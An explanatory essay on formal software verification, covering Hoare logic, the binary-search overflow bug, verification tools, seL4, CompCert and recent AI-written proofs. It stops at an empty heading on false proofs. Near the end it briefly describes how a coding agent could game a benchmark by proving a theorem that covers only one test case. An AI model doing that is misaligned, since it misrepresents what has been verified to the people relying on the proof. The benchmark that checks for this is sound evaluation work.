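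Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when Q finishes. Hoare gave a rule for each kind of statement in a small programming language, so that a proof about a whole program could be built from proofs about its statements. He credited the approach to Robert Floyd, and in *Program logics, first lecture*, Leroy (2021) traces it to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing.

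### The loop invariant

A loop is the hard part because nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. The solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and still true after every pass. For binary search it has three parts:

1. 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n.
2. Every element before position low is less than t.
3. Every element at position high or later is greater than t.

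At the start, low is 0 and high is n. No elements come before position 0 or after position n − 1, so no element can make the second or third part false.

Now suppose the invariant holds when another pass begins. Since low is less than high, their average rounded down is at least low and less than high, so mid is a position in the list. If A[mid] is less than t, everything before it is also less than t, because the list is sorted. Setting low to mid + 1 therefore keeps the second part true, and low still does not exceed high. If A[mid] is greater than t, everything after it is too, so setting high to mid keeps the third part true. If A[mid] equals t, the program returns mid, which is what the postcondition requires.

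The loop can otherwise end only when low is no longer less than high. They are then equal, by the first part of the invariant, so every position is either before low, where the elements are too small, or at high or later, where they are too large. Therefore t is not in the list, and "absent" is the right answer.

The argument works like mathematical induction, as Meyer points out in *Getting a Program Right (7)*. The starting values of low and high correspond to the base case, and each pass corresponds to the induction step.

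Hoare's rules describe a program's result only if the program finishes, so termination needs a separate proof. If a programmer wrote low = mid instead of low = mid + 1, all three parts of the invariant would still hold after each pass, but a search with low at 3 and high at 4 could repeat forever. To prove termination, one finds a whole number that never goes below zero and shrinks on every pass. Here that number can be high − low, because each pass that doesn't return either raises low or lowers high. An article in Communications of the ACM shows that such a number can also give a limit on the running time. Each pass at least halves high − low, so a search of a billion elements takes at most 30 passes.

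### The overflow defect

The proof is correct for mathematical integers, but the program can still fail on a real computer. A 32-bit signed integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose the list has 1.6 billion elements and t is in the upper half. After the first pass, low is 800,000,001 and high is 1,600,000,000. Their sum, about 2.4 billion, is too large, and in Java it wraps round to about −1.9 billion. Half of that is still negative, so it is not a valid position in the list.

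Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that his own code in Java's standard library had contained this mistake for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bentley had published a version with the same mistake in *Programming Pearls*, along with a proof that it was correct. The proof wrongly assumes that mid always lies between low and high, which is true of the average of two integers but not always of the value the machine calculates.

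The usual fix is to compute mid as low + (high − low) / 2, which never produces a number larger than high. Bloch also suggested a fix for C programs, but he corrected it in 2008 because the C standard does not define what happens when a sum of signed integers overflows.

A verification tool can catch the defect only if it accounts for the limited size of machine integers. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, treats its ordinary integers as unlimited, so Dasdan added a line requiring each intermediate result to fit in 32 bits. Dafny could not prove that the faulty formula met this requirement, but it proved that the repaired one did. The Viper Project's *Overflow Checking* explains that Gobra, a verifier for the Go language, similarly checks for overflow only if the user turns the check on. With an example list too long to index with 32-bit integers, the repaired program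 passed Gobra's check using 64-bit integers but failed using 32-bit ones.

Bloch sensibly concluded that programmers have to test programs as well as prove them correct. But testing would have been a poor way to find this bug, because it appears only in lists of about a billion elements or more, and few computers in the 1980s could have held one. Trying to prove the program correct for 32-bit integers would expose the bug without any list. Hoare had warned in 1969 that computer arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic, and had proposed that a proof state explicitly how it assumes the machine handles overflow.

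### Deductive verification

The proof above took several paragraphs for eight lines of code, so verifying larger programs by hand is slow and error-prone. In deductive verification, a programmer writes the precondition, postcondition and invariants into the code, and a tool turns them into logical conditions for an automatic solver to check. Dafny works this way, and so does SPARK, a version of the Ada language for critical software.

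The conditions come from rules like Hoare's. His rule for assignment works backwards. For low ≤ high to be true after the line low = mid + 1, the statement mid + 1 ≤ high must be true before it. The tool therefore has to establish that

if low ≤ mid < high, then mid + 1 ≤ high

The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning whole numbers that make the first half true and the second false. There are none, so the condition holds. Real conditions are longer. SMT-LIB (2020), a public collection of solver problems, includes a single overflow check, from a binary search in SPARK, that consists of 49 logical statements. The recorded answer is "unsat", meaning no values make all of the statements true, so the overflow cannot happen.

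The programmer still has to find most of the invariants. AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants*, part of the SPARK documentation, explains that the tool can handle some simple loops by itself but generally needs the user to supply the invariants. When a proof fails, the program may be wrong, or the solver may have missed a valid proof.

A proof can also establish very little if the specification is too weak. Dafny's tutorial gives the example of a function that returns the absolute value of a number x, with the postcondition that the result is not negative. Dafny verifies the function but cannot then prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3. When it checks code that calls a function, it uses only the function's postcondition, and a function that always returned 0 would satisfy this one. Adding the requirement that the result be either x or −x fixes the problem.

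The translator and the solver belong to the trusted base, since a mistake in either could cause a false claim to be accepted as proved. In 2010 a user of Frama-C, a set of tools for verifying C programs, reported that binary search with the faulty midpoint no longer passed after an update to the solver. The earlier version had evidently accepted it. Virgile (2010) replied on the project's mailing list and explained why the failed proof was an improvement.

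### Model checking

A model checker starts from the initial state of a finite model and checks every state the model can reach, so it needs no invariants. If a state breaks a rule, the tool reports the steps that led there.

Suppose integers had only four bits, so that they ran from −8 to 7, and the list had seven elements. A model of binary search can leave out the elements and let the search discard either half on each pass. Its state is then the pair (low, high), which starts at (0, 7). Discarding the lower half gives (4, 7). The sum 4 + 7 is 11, which wraps round to −5, so mid is negative. The model checker reports the sequence (0, 7), (4, 7) as its counterexample. With the repaired formula, the checker visits all 15 reachable pairs and finds no error.

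That result covers only seven elements and four-bit integers, not every list or every computer. The number of states also grows quickly with the size of the model. Ten processes with ten states each have up to 10 billion combinations. Engineers therefore often check a simplified design instead of the program itself. They can describe the design in TLA+, a specification language with its own model checker. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports that Amazon Web Services used TLA+ to check how its DynamoDB database copies data and recovers from faults. In such designs, errors may appear only when several computers act in an unusual order that a tester would be unlikely to reproduce.

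Some tools combine methods to overcome the limit on size. The CProver manual shows how CBMC, a model checker for C, can prove properties of binary search for any number of loop iterations if the programmer supplies a loop invariant.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with a simpler description that includes all of them, such as a range. If x is between 0 and 10 and y is between 5 and 20, then x + y is between 5 and 30. An analyser goes through the whole program with ranges in place of numbers. At a loop it repeats the calculation until the ranges stop growing, and it widens them if that would take too long. The final ranges are loop invariants, which the analyser has found automatically.

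Astrée, which Airbus has used on flight-control software, applies this method to C programs and looks for errors such as overflow and division by zero. Because the ranges include every possible run, an analysis without warnings proves that these errors cannot happen. But the ranges also include combinations of values that never happen, which can cause false alarms.

The repaired midpoint formula, low + (high − low) / 2, can trigger a false alarm. In a list of 1.6 billion elements, low can be almost 1.6 billion, and half of high − low can be 0.8 billion. An analyser that tracks only ranges adds these to get 2.4 billion and warns of an overflow. In a real run, low and high − low cannot both be that large, because they add up to high. The same analyser would correctly warn about the original formula, so its user could not tell the good program from the bad one. An analysis that also tracks relations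 between variables can remove the false alarm, but it takes more time and memory.

Even then, the analyser would not prove that binary search finds t. Tools like Astrée mostly check for faults that would be errors in any program, but the correct result of a search depends on what the program is for.

### Proof assistants

With a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly called Coq) or Lean, a person directs the proof and the computer checks every step. This makes it possible to prove almost anything a mathematician could, including statements about infinitely many cases.

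A small example is the proof that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Suppose addition is defined by the rules a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. The user tells the proof assistant to use induction on n, since checking finitely many values could not prove the claim for all of them. For n = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If the claim is true for n, the second rule gives 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1, so it is also true for n + 1.

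The user can call on large automatic procedures to find steps, but only the kernel, a comparatively small part of the proof assistant, can accept a theorem as proved. The kernel checks each step against the rules of the logic, so a bug in a search procedure may waste the user's time but cannot produce a false theorem unless the kernel also has a bug. The method is laborious because a proof about a real program can be many times longer than the program.

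| Method | Examples | What the tool does by itself | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive verification | SPARK, Dafny | Derives the logical conditions and tries to prove them | The user writes specifications and most invariants, and the solver may fail on a true claim |
| Model checking | TLA+ | Explores every state and reports a counterexample | The model must be finite and small enough to search |
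| Abstract interpretation | Astrée | Finds invariants and checks for common errors | Some warnings are false, and most specifications are out of reach |
| Proof assistant | Isabelle, Rocq, Lean | Checks every step with a small kernel | A person has to direct much of the proof |

The methods can find different faults in the same system. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied Dafny, Isabelle and the model checker FDR4 to models of the control software for three robots. The models were extracted from Java code. Dafny checked single transitions against their conditions, while FDR4 searched the whole model for states in which the controller could get stuck. They had to give the variables small finite ranges to make that search possible. In a robot that looks for chemical leaks, only Isabelle revealed a defect in the mode in which one controller finishes its work. Wei and colleagues also added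 a check for proofs that had passed because the specification was simply "true".

### From specification to machine code

The specification of a large system usually describes what the system does without describing how. A program refines such a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do.

Suppose a specification describes a set of blocked card numbers and two operations, adding a number and testing whether a number is in the set. The program keeps the numbers in a sorted list. To prove that the program refines the specification, one first defines a list as corresponding to a set when the list is sorted and contains exactly the members of the set. Then one proves that each operation of the program preserves this correspondence and gives an answer that the specification allows.

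If the set contains 3, 8 and 12, adding 10 must turn the list into 3, 8, 10, 12. A program that put 10 at the end would break the correspondence. Binary search for 10 would then look at 12, discard it and everything after it, and report that the card is not blocked. The proof of binary search would still be valid, but its precondition would be false. Refinement catches this mistake because it covers the operations together.

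Refinement can proceed in stages, from the specification to a detailed design, then to source code, and finally to the binary, the instructions that the processor runs. If each stage refines the one before, the binary refines the specification. The last stage matters because a compiler bug could turn a correct source program into an incorrect binary. One solution is to prove the compiler correct once and for all, as Xavier Leroy and his colleagues did in Rocq for CompCert, a compiler for C. Another is to check each binary against its source code after compilation.

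Hoare foresaw such a chain of proofs in 1969, writing that once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware's logic correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence. The specification also limits it, because a refinement proof carries over to the program only the properties that the specification describes.

### Rice's theorem

No tool can do all of this automatically for every program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property. The proof applies to any property of this kind that some programs have and others don't.

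The reason is easiest to see for one property, always returning 0. If a tool could decide whether any given program has this property, it could also decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. To test a program Q, one would apply the tool to a new program that runs Q and then returns 0. The new program always returns 0 if Q finishes and returns nothing if Q runs forever.

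The theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle a model checker could try them all. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this exception is little help in practice.

The theorem rules out a tool that handles every program, always answers and is always right, but people can still prove particular programs correct. Practical tools give up some part of that combination. Abstract interpretation may give false warnings, and a solver may return "unknown". Model checkers accept only finite models, while SPARK leaves out Ada features that would make programs hard to analyse. Dafny and the proof assistants need people to supply the invariants and arguments that the tools cannot find. A competent programmer usually has some reason to believe that a loop works, and an invariant often states that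 reason precisely.

A prover may answer "unknown" because of details that have nothing to do with the program. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes SPARK code for moving data in memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the latest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof because it searched for arguments differently. Ochem, an executive at AdaCore, which develops the SPARK tools, estimated that repairing the proof by hand would take several days.

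## How have formally verified systems performed?

Developers have proved only a few sizeable programs correct. Some of these have been in use for many years, and outside researchers have tried hard to find faults in others. Almost all the faults found were in the unproved parts around the proved code, in the specification, or in the tools.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a fault in it can disrupt everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel designed to be as small as possible. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that the C code correctly implements a detailed design, which in turn correctly implements the specification.

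The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and left out the code that starts the kernel. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for every line of C it covered.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. The team estimated that another kernel of this kind would take eight person-years including the proof, twice what a standard cost model predicts for ordinary development. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost at $362 per line, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria. The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000,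 which the 2014 paper corrects as a typing error. The comparison favours seL4 somewhat, because the rule of thumb is for certified software and the $362 covers only development and proof.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144, mostly typing errors, misread specifications and places that someone had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code checked for zero. Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

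The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect, meaning a departure from the specification, in the verified code since 2009. The proof rules out such defects if its assumptions hold, so this record is mainly evidence that the prover and the model of the C language are sound. Over the same period, developers found defects in unverified versions of seL4, such as the multicore version, and small defects in every class of unproved code in the verified versions. These are the project's own figures, and multicore code is harder to write, but the same group worked on both the verified and unverified versions.

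A high-speed route for passing messages between programs allows a closer comparison. In 2009, before this route was verified, a message took 224 processor cycles. The team later verified it and found a few defects in rare cases. Fixing them raised the time to 259 cycles, and further optimisation reduced it to 227.

A proof holds for the real system only if everything it assumes without proof is correct. These assumed parts are called the trusted base. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the kernel's trusted base, which includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the processor, and devices such as network cards that can write to memory directly. A faulty driver for such a device could overwrite the kernel.

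The developers acknowledge that one assumption is false. Their proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets assumes that the model includes every way information could leak, but the model leaves out timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

When Klein and colleagues first presented the kernel, they claimed "0 bugs" on their opening slide, with the footnote "conditions apply". In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but the team later removed this assumption for some processors by checking the binary against the C code, which took about two more person-years.

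### A metro line and an airliner

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its builders wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers refine a specification into code step by step and prove that each step is consistent with the one before. They produced about 86,000 lines of Ada and reported finding no faults in the proved code during later testing or the first period of service.

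The proof could not prevent hardware errors, so the line's computers store each value with a check code that reveals most of them. This is close to the combination of proof and probability that Littlewood suggested.

In 2003 the analysis tool Astrée examined 132,000 lines of C from the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software in about an hour and twenty minutes and showed that the code contained none of the run-time errors it checks for. The analysis could not show that the aircraft would respond correctly to the pilot.

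### Random tests of compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) points out that an error in the compiler could undermine Airbus's work. The researchers spent three years looking for such errors with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Csmith avoids operations whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, so each program has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the binaries and compared the results. If one result differed from the rest, they suspected the compiler that produced it.

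This vote would fail if most compilers made the same mistake. But the testers never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result, although program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The testers suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways.

Researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Each compiler, including several used for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of the widely used compiler GCC, for example, produced a program that treated 1 as greater than 255.

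One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which Leroy and his colleagues proved correct in Rocq. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that produced wrong code, all in the unproved front end, which reads the source program. One made compiled programs treat −1 as greater than 1.

Two more bugs came from an error in the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction stores that number in a signed 16-bit field, which is too small to hold it. The description omitted this limit. The assembler, the tool that turns such instructions into binary, rejected the number, as CompCert's developers had relied on it to do.

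The testers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which optimises the program and is covered by the proof. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs they reported were in the middle end. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to their reports. By early 2011, the testers had spent about six years of processor time testing the latest version without finding wrong code, whereas Csmith had found wrong code within hours in each commercial compiler they tested.

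This is strong evidence, but Csmith's test programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. CompCert also optimises less aggressively than GCC, so there are fewer opportunities for bugs.

The proof guarantees that any code CompCert produces is correct, but not that CompCert will compile every program. The testers made it crash a handful of times. *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Regehr, one of the testers, includes a reply to him that describes more such failures. After CompCert gained 64-bit integers, Csmith found cases the developers had missed, in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. For a safety-critical program, stopping with an error is much better than silently producing wrong code.

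### Bugs in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent when messages go missing or a computer crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, disrupting the network and file system, and checking whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

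| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server could crash if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a repeated request takes effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
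| Proved protocols | 0 | |

One bug in Chapar's connecting code shows how a system can fail despite a valid proof. The algorithm was proved correct on the assumption that the network delivers every message exactly once, but the connecting code used UDP, a network protocol that can lose or repeat messages. If a client stores "NA" and replaces it with "Request", and the network then repeats the first message, the old value overwrites the new one. Another client could then read the reply to a request that no longer seems to exist.

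The researchers spent more than eight months searching for errors in the verified systems' protocols and found none. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers found many protocol bugs when they reviewed known bugs in mature systems without proofs. The parts of the verified systems that did contain bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so developers knew where to concentrate further testing. The researchers' tests for those parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

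Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study could have missed bugs in parts it examined less closely, such as the operating system. Jones (2017) objected to the study's comparison with unverified systems in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list. He argued that the fair question, which the study did not try to answer, is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources.

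### Two gaps that a proof leaves

Most of these faults arose because the model did not match the machine or the specification did not match what was needed. Only the faults in the verification tools could have led someone to accept an invalid proof.

A proof applies to a model of the system, and the real system may behave differently. CompCert's model of the PowerPC had no limit on the size of a number, and in Chapar's model the network never lost a message. Engineers can test such assumptions by running the real system and comparing its behavior with the model's.

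Comparing a specification with the need is harder than comparing code with a specification, because nobody has written the need down exactly. Klein and colleagues noted that a cynic might say a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification, and they conceded that their proof does not guarantee the behaviour a user expects. But their specification was a third the size of the C code and used simpler concepts, so it was easier for people to review.

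The team later narrowed this gap by proving security properties of the specification, for example that a program cannot change data without authorisation. These properties are closer to what a buyer of the kernel wants. The proof took only 7.4 person-months because the team could reason about the specification and rely on refinement to extend the result to the code. The seL4 developers still test verified code to check that the specification describes what they intended.

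In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with a statement of the properties proved, the system they were proved of, and everything the proof assumes. This would help buyers of systems such as seL4, which has proofs of different properties on different processors. A buyer who knows only that seL4 is "verified" could choose a version without the proof they need.

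### The objections of 1979 and 1988

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published the best-known attack on program proofs, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read its proof, explained it to colleagues, simplified it and used it in further work. They thought nobody would do this for a program's proof, which would be long and tedious, so the proof would not deserve the same trust.

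Early skeptics of formal verification had good practical reasons for doubt. In the late 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify a secure version of the Unix kernel. After five person-years, the team had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs, and the simplifications needed for verification had made the kernel about ten times slower.

Machine checking answers much of the argument that proofs need human readers. Nobody needs to read all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, because Isabelle checks every step. Mathematicians now also use machine checking for proofs that are too long to check by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Georges Gonthier used Rocq in 2005 to check the four-colour theorem, whose 1976 proof had relied on computer calculation.

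People still have to judge the specification and assumptions, and their judgment depends on the kind of social process De Millo and his colleagues described. Keles makes this point about seL4 and CompCert, which earned trust partly because experts reviewed them extensively and built other verified systems on them.

The 1979 paper also argued that real programs have very complicated specifications and change constantly, and that a small change can have a large effect. The effort of verifying changes is the best documented of these problems. The seL4 team took a day to design and write a simple new system call and less than a week to prove it correct. But another new feature, which changed less than 5% of the code, broke many invariants, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Even so, the team kept the proof up to date as the kernel changed,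 and by 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

Small changes can have large effects, so testing one input reveals little about the next. This is a reason to use proof, but it also means that a proof of an old version does not establish that a new one is correct. The objection about complicated specifications still holds for much software, although people can define exactly what a kernel or a compiler should do. Keles compares kernels and compilers to a car's engine, and a user interface to its seat, for which there is no formula.

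In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in Communications of the ACM. He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm or an abstract machine but can't guarantee what a computer will do, because running a program is a physical process and only experience can show that the physical machine behaves like the abstract one.

Fetzer was right about this, and seL4's developers agree that engineers have to check assumptions about the physical world by other means. But this is true of all engineering calculations. The formula for stress in a boiler plate describes an ideal cylinder, and it was useful because engineers could test how closely real boilers matched it. A proof about a program can similarly remove one large source of failure and leave a list of assumptions to test. Fetzer's argument is a much stronger objection to presenting a proof as a guarantee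 about the finished product.

### Comparisons with other methods

No one has run a controlled comparison of accident rates between verified systems and similar systems built with the same money and care but without proofs. Such a study would be hard to do because coding errors rarely cause accidents in the industries that pay for proof. Existing comparisons count defects, some of which would never hurt anyone.

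The skill of the developers also makes the results hard to interpret. The seL4 project reports that even its unverified versions have fewer defects per line than ordinary software. Some of the difference between seL4 and an ordinary kernel therefore comes from its developers or its small size rather than from the proof.

The systems with the most complete proofs are small. The verified part of seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, far fewer than a complete desktop operating system. Attempts to verify larger systems have not always succeeded. Klein and colleagues describe Verisoft XT, a German project that tried to prove the functional correctness of Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one computer. The team abandoned that proof and instead demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, idealised program. Lists of verified systems leave out attempts like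 this one, so they make success look more common than it is.

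## What do proofs written by AI establish?

The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, more effort than most software projects could devote to a proof. Large language models, AI systems that generate text and program code, can now write much of such a proof. But they also make mistakes that look convincing, so their proofs need to be checked. Software has to do the checking because people cannot read millions of lines.

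### How an unreliable author can produce a reliable proof

A proof assistant accepts a theorem only after its kernel has checked every step, whoever wrote them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Suppose a model has to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. Two rules define reversal, with + joining lists end to end:

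```
reverse([]) = []
reverse([x] + rest) = reverse(rest) + [x]
```

The model tries induction on the length of the list. The empty list causes no trouble, but for a longer list the proof assistant reports a goal that the model has not proved:

reverse(reverse(rest) + [x]) = [x] + rest

The model now proposes a helper rule, reverse(a + b) = reverse(a) + reverse(b), which looks plausible but is false. If a is [1] and b is [2], the left side is [2, 1] and the right side is [1, 2]. The checker rejects every proof of this rule that the model submits. The model then swaps the order to get reverse(a + b) = reverse(b) + reverse(a), which is true, and proves it by a second induction. This rule turns the left side of the unproved goal into [x] + reverse(reverse(rest)), which equals [x] + rest by the induction hypothesis, and the kernel accepts the theorem.

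The false rule wasted time but does not appear in the finished proof. Even if the model needs about a hundred attempts on average, the accepted proof is as sound as an expert's.

Reviewers can then concentrate on the statement of the theorem. *libshrincs* (2026) is a C implementation of part of a signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin. Language models wrote most of its Rocq proofs under human guidance. Its developers suggest reviewing the definitions, the assumptions and the final theorem, and letting Rocq check the proof steps.

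Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used an AI system to produce a new proof of Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library, in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees. The library's original developers had reported that verifying it took three people five months. The comparison favours the AI system because it started with a description of what each public function must do and a fixed collection of trusted definitions and arithmetic facts. The same system also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher against its published standard. Nobody had verified that code before, so this result is better evidence that the method works on new problems.

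### Signal's encryption code

The messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp use the Signal protocol to encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had verified the cryptographic core of libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol. The work took four weeks and used a system called AlphaProof Code.

According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers worked with language models to translate Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, then wrote the proofs in Lean. Agents also audited the result and selected 1% of the codebase for people to examine again.

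Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of the Lean code contain the reasoning about the protocol, and the other 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the instructions in the compiled library. Because the proof is about the binary, a compiler bug cannot undermine it. But a mistake could still do so if it is in the description the agents first had to write in Lean of how an ARM processor executes each instruction and how Linux runs a program.

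According to Libnanews' *Signal*, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description. That is only 0.4% of the total, but almost three times as long as the seL4 kernel's entire C code.

The theorems cover the first exchange of keys between two people and the later key changes, which limit how much an attacker can read after stealing a key. They rely on the assumption that the low-level cryptographic components behave as described. They do not cover the rest of the app, so a version with extra code that copied each message before encrypting it could still contain a correctly proved library.

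DeepMind's researchers also put two old, long-fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. For each, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure. This is a good way to test a specification, because faulty code might satisfy one that is too weak. But two known bugs are a small sample, and a specification could rule out both and still omit something important.

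UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified and did not disclose the cost. Earlier verification work on Signal's code also made the job faster. The four weeks are elapsed time, whereas seL4's 20 years are person-years of work, so dividing one by the other would not show how much work was saved.

### Turning tests into theorems

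A month earlier, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and the verification company Theorem had published a project that covered far more programs but proved much less about each. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program very many generated inputs and watches for crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude converted these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the code behind one of 239 entry points does not crash under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs.

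Attempting the proofs exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. An image decoder failed only when the input was about 64 megabytes and the program used more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because those run faster, so they were unlikely to find this bug. In another library, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its allotted memory. Claude also fixed bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

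The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library, but their length doesn't measure how much they establish. Theorems of this kind show that a program never crashes, which would also be true of a decompressor that always returned an empty file. The seL4 proof had only 200,000 lines but showed that the kernel did everything its specification required.

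Anthropic stresses that the verified libraries may still contain bugs. The proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a model of Linux. Most phones and desktop computers have ARM or x86 processors, so they run different binaries compiled from the same source code. Fixing a bug in the source code helps people who use those devices too, but the proofs apply only to the RISC-V binaries.

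### Is specification now the bottleneck?

DeepMind's researchers wrote that most of their effort on Signal's code went into specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* also reports that, in a smaller project on cryptographic proofs, writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than proving the theorems. Language models tended to produce definitions that worked but were hard to read, and people had to check each one against its intended meaning.

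The company Theorem disagrees that this work must grow with the amount of code. Its *lf-lean* describes a program that generates the specifications for a class of tasks, so people only need to review the generator. Theorem used it to have AI translate material from Rocq to Lean and prove the translations correct, and claims this was 350 times faster than verifying them by hand. Translation suits this approach unusually well because the original supplies the specification.

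For a cipher with a published standard, or a theorem that a program never crashes, people have already decided what the program should do. But for a brake controller, somebody still has to decide when it may release the brakes. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

An Anthropic experiment measured how much giving a model the right rule helps it find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a benchmark of 21 known bugs in four open-source projects. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code and counted a bug as found if the model supplied an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently.

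| Method | Found when the model had to infer the rule | Found when researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

No proof assistant checked these informal proofs, so the results show how well a model can reason about code, not how well it can complete a formal proof. The comparison also exaggerates the difficulty of specification, because telling the model which rule the code broke gave it a strong hint about where to look. Still, inferring the rule was clearly much harder than applying it.

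Models are getting better at finding these bugs. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, since newer models recognised most of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

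AI models can write bad specifications. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench*, a benchmark for AI coding agents, therefore checks both whether Lean accepts a theorem and whether the theorem expresses the right requirement. Its simplest task is a function that adds two numbers, with a test that 1 plus 2 equals 3. An agent could turn that test into a theorem and prove it, but the theorem would cover only that pair of numbers, whereas a useful one would cover every pair.

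The danger is greater when the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof. A misreading of a requirement may end up in both the specification and the program, and the proof will show only that the two agree. For the same reason, aviation requires someone other than the author to verify critical work. DeepMind's expert review of every specification is a sensible protection, but it uses up the human time that AI-written proofs were supposed to save.

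### False proofs that passed the checker

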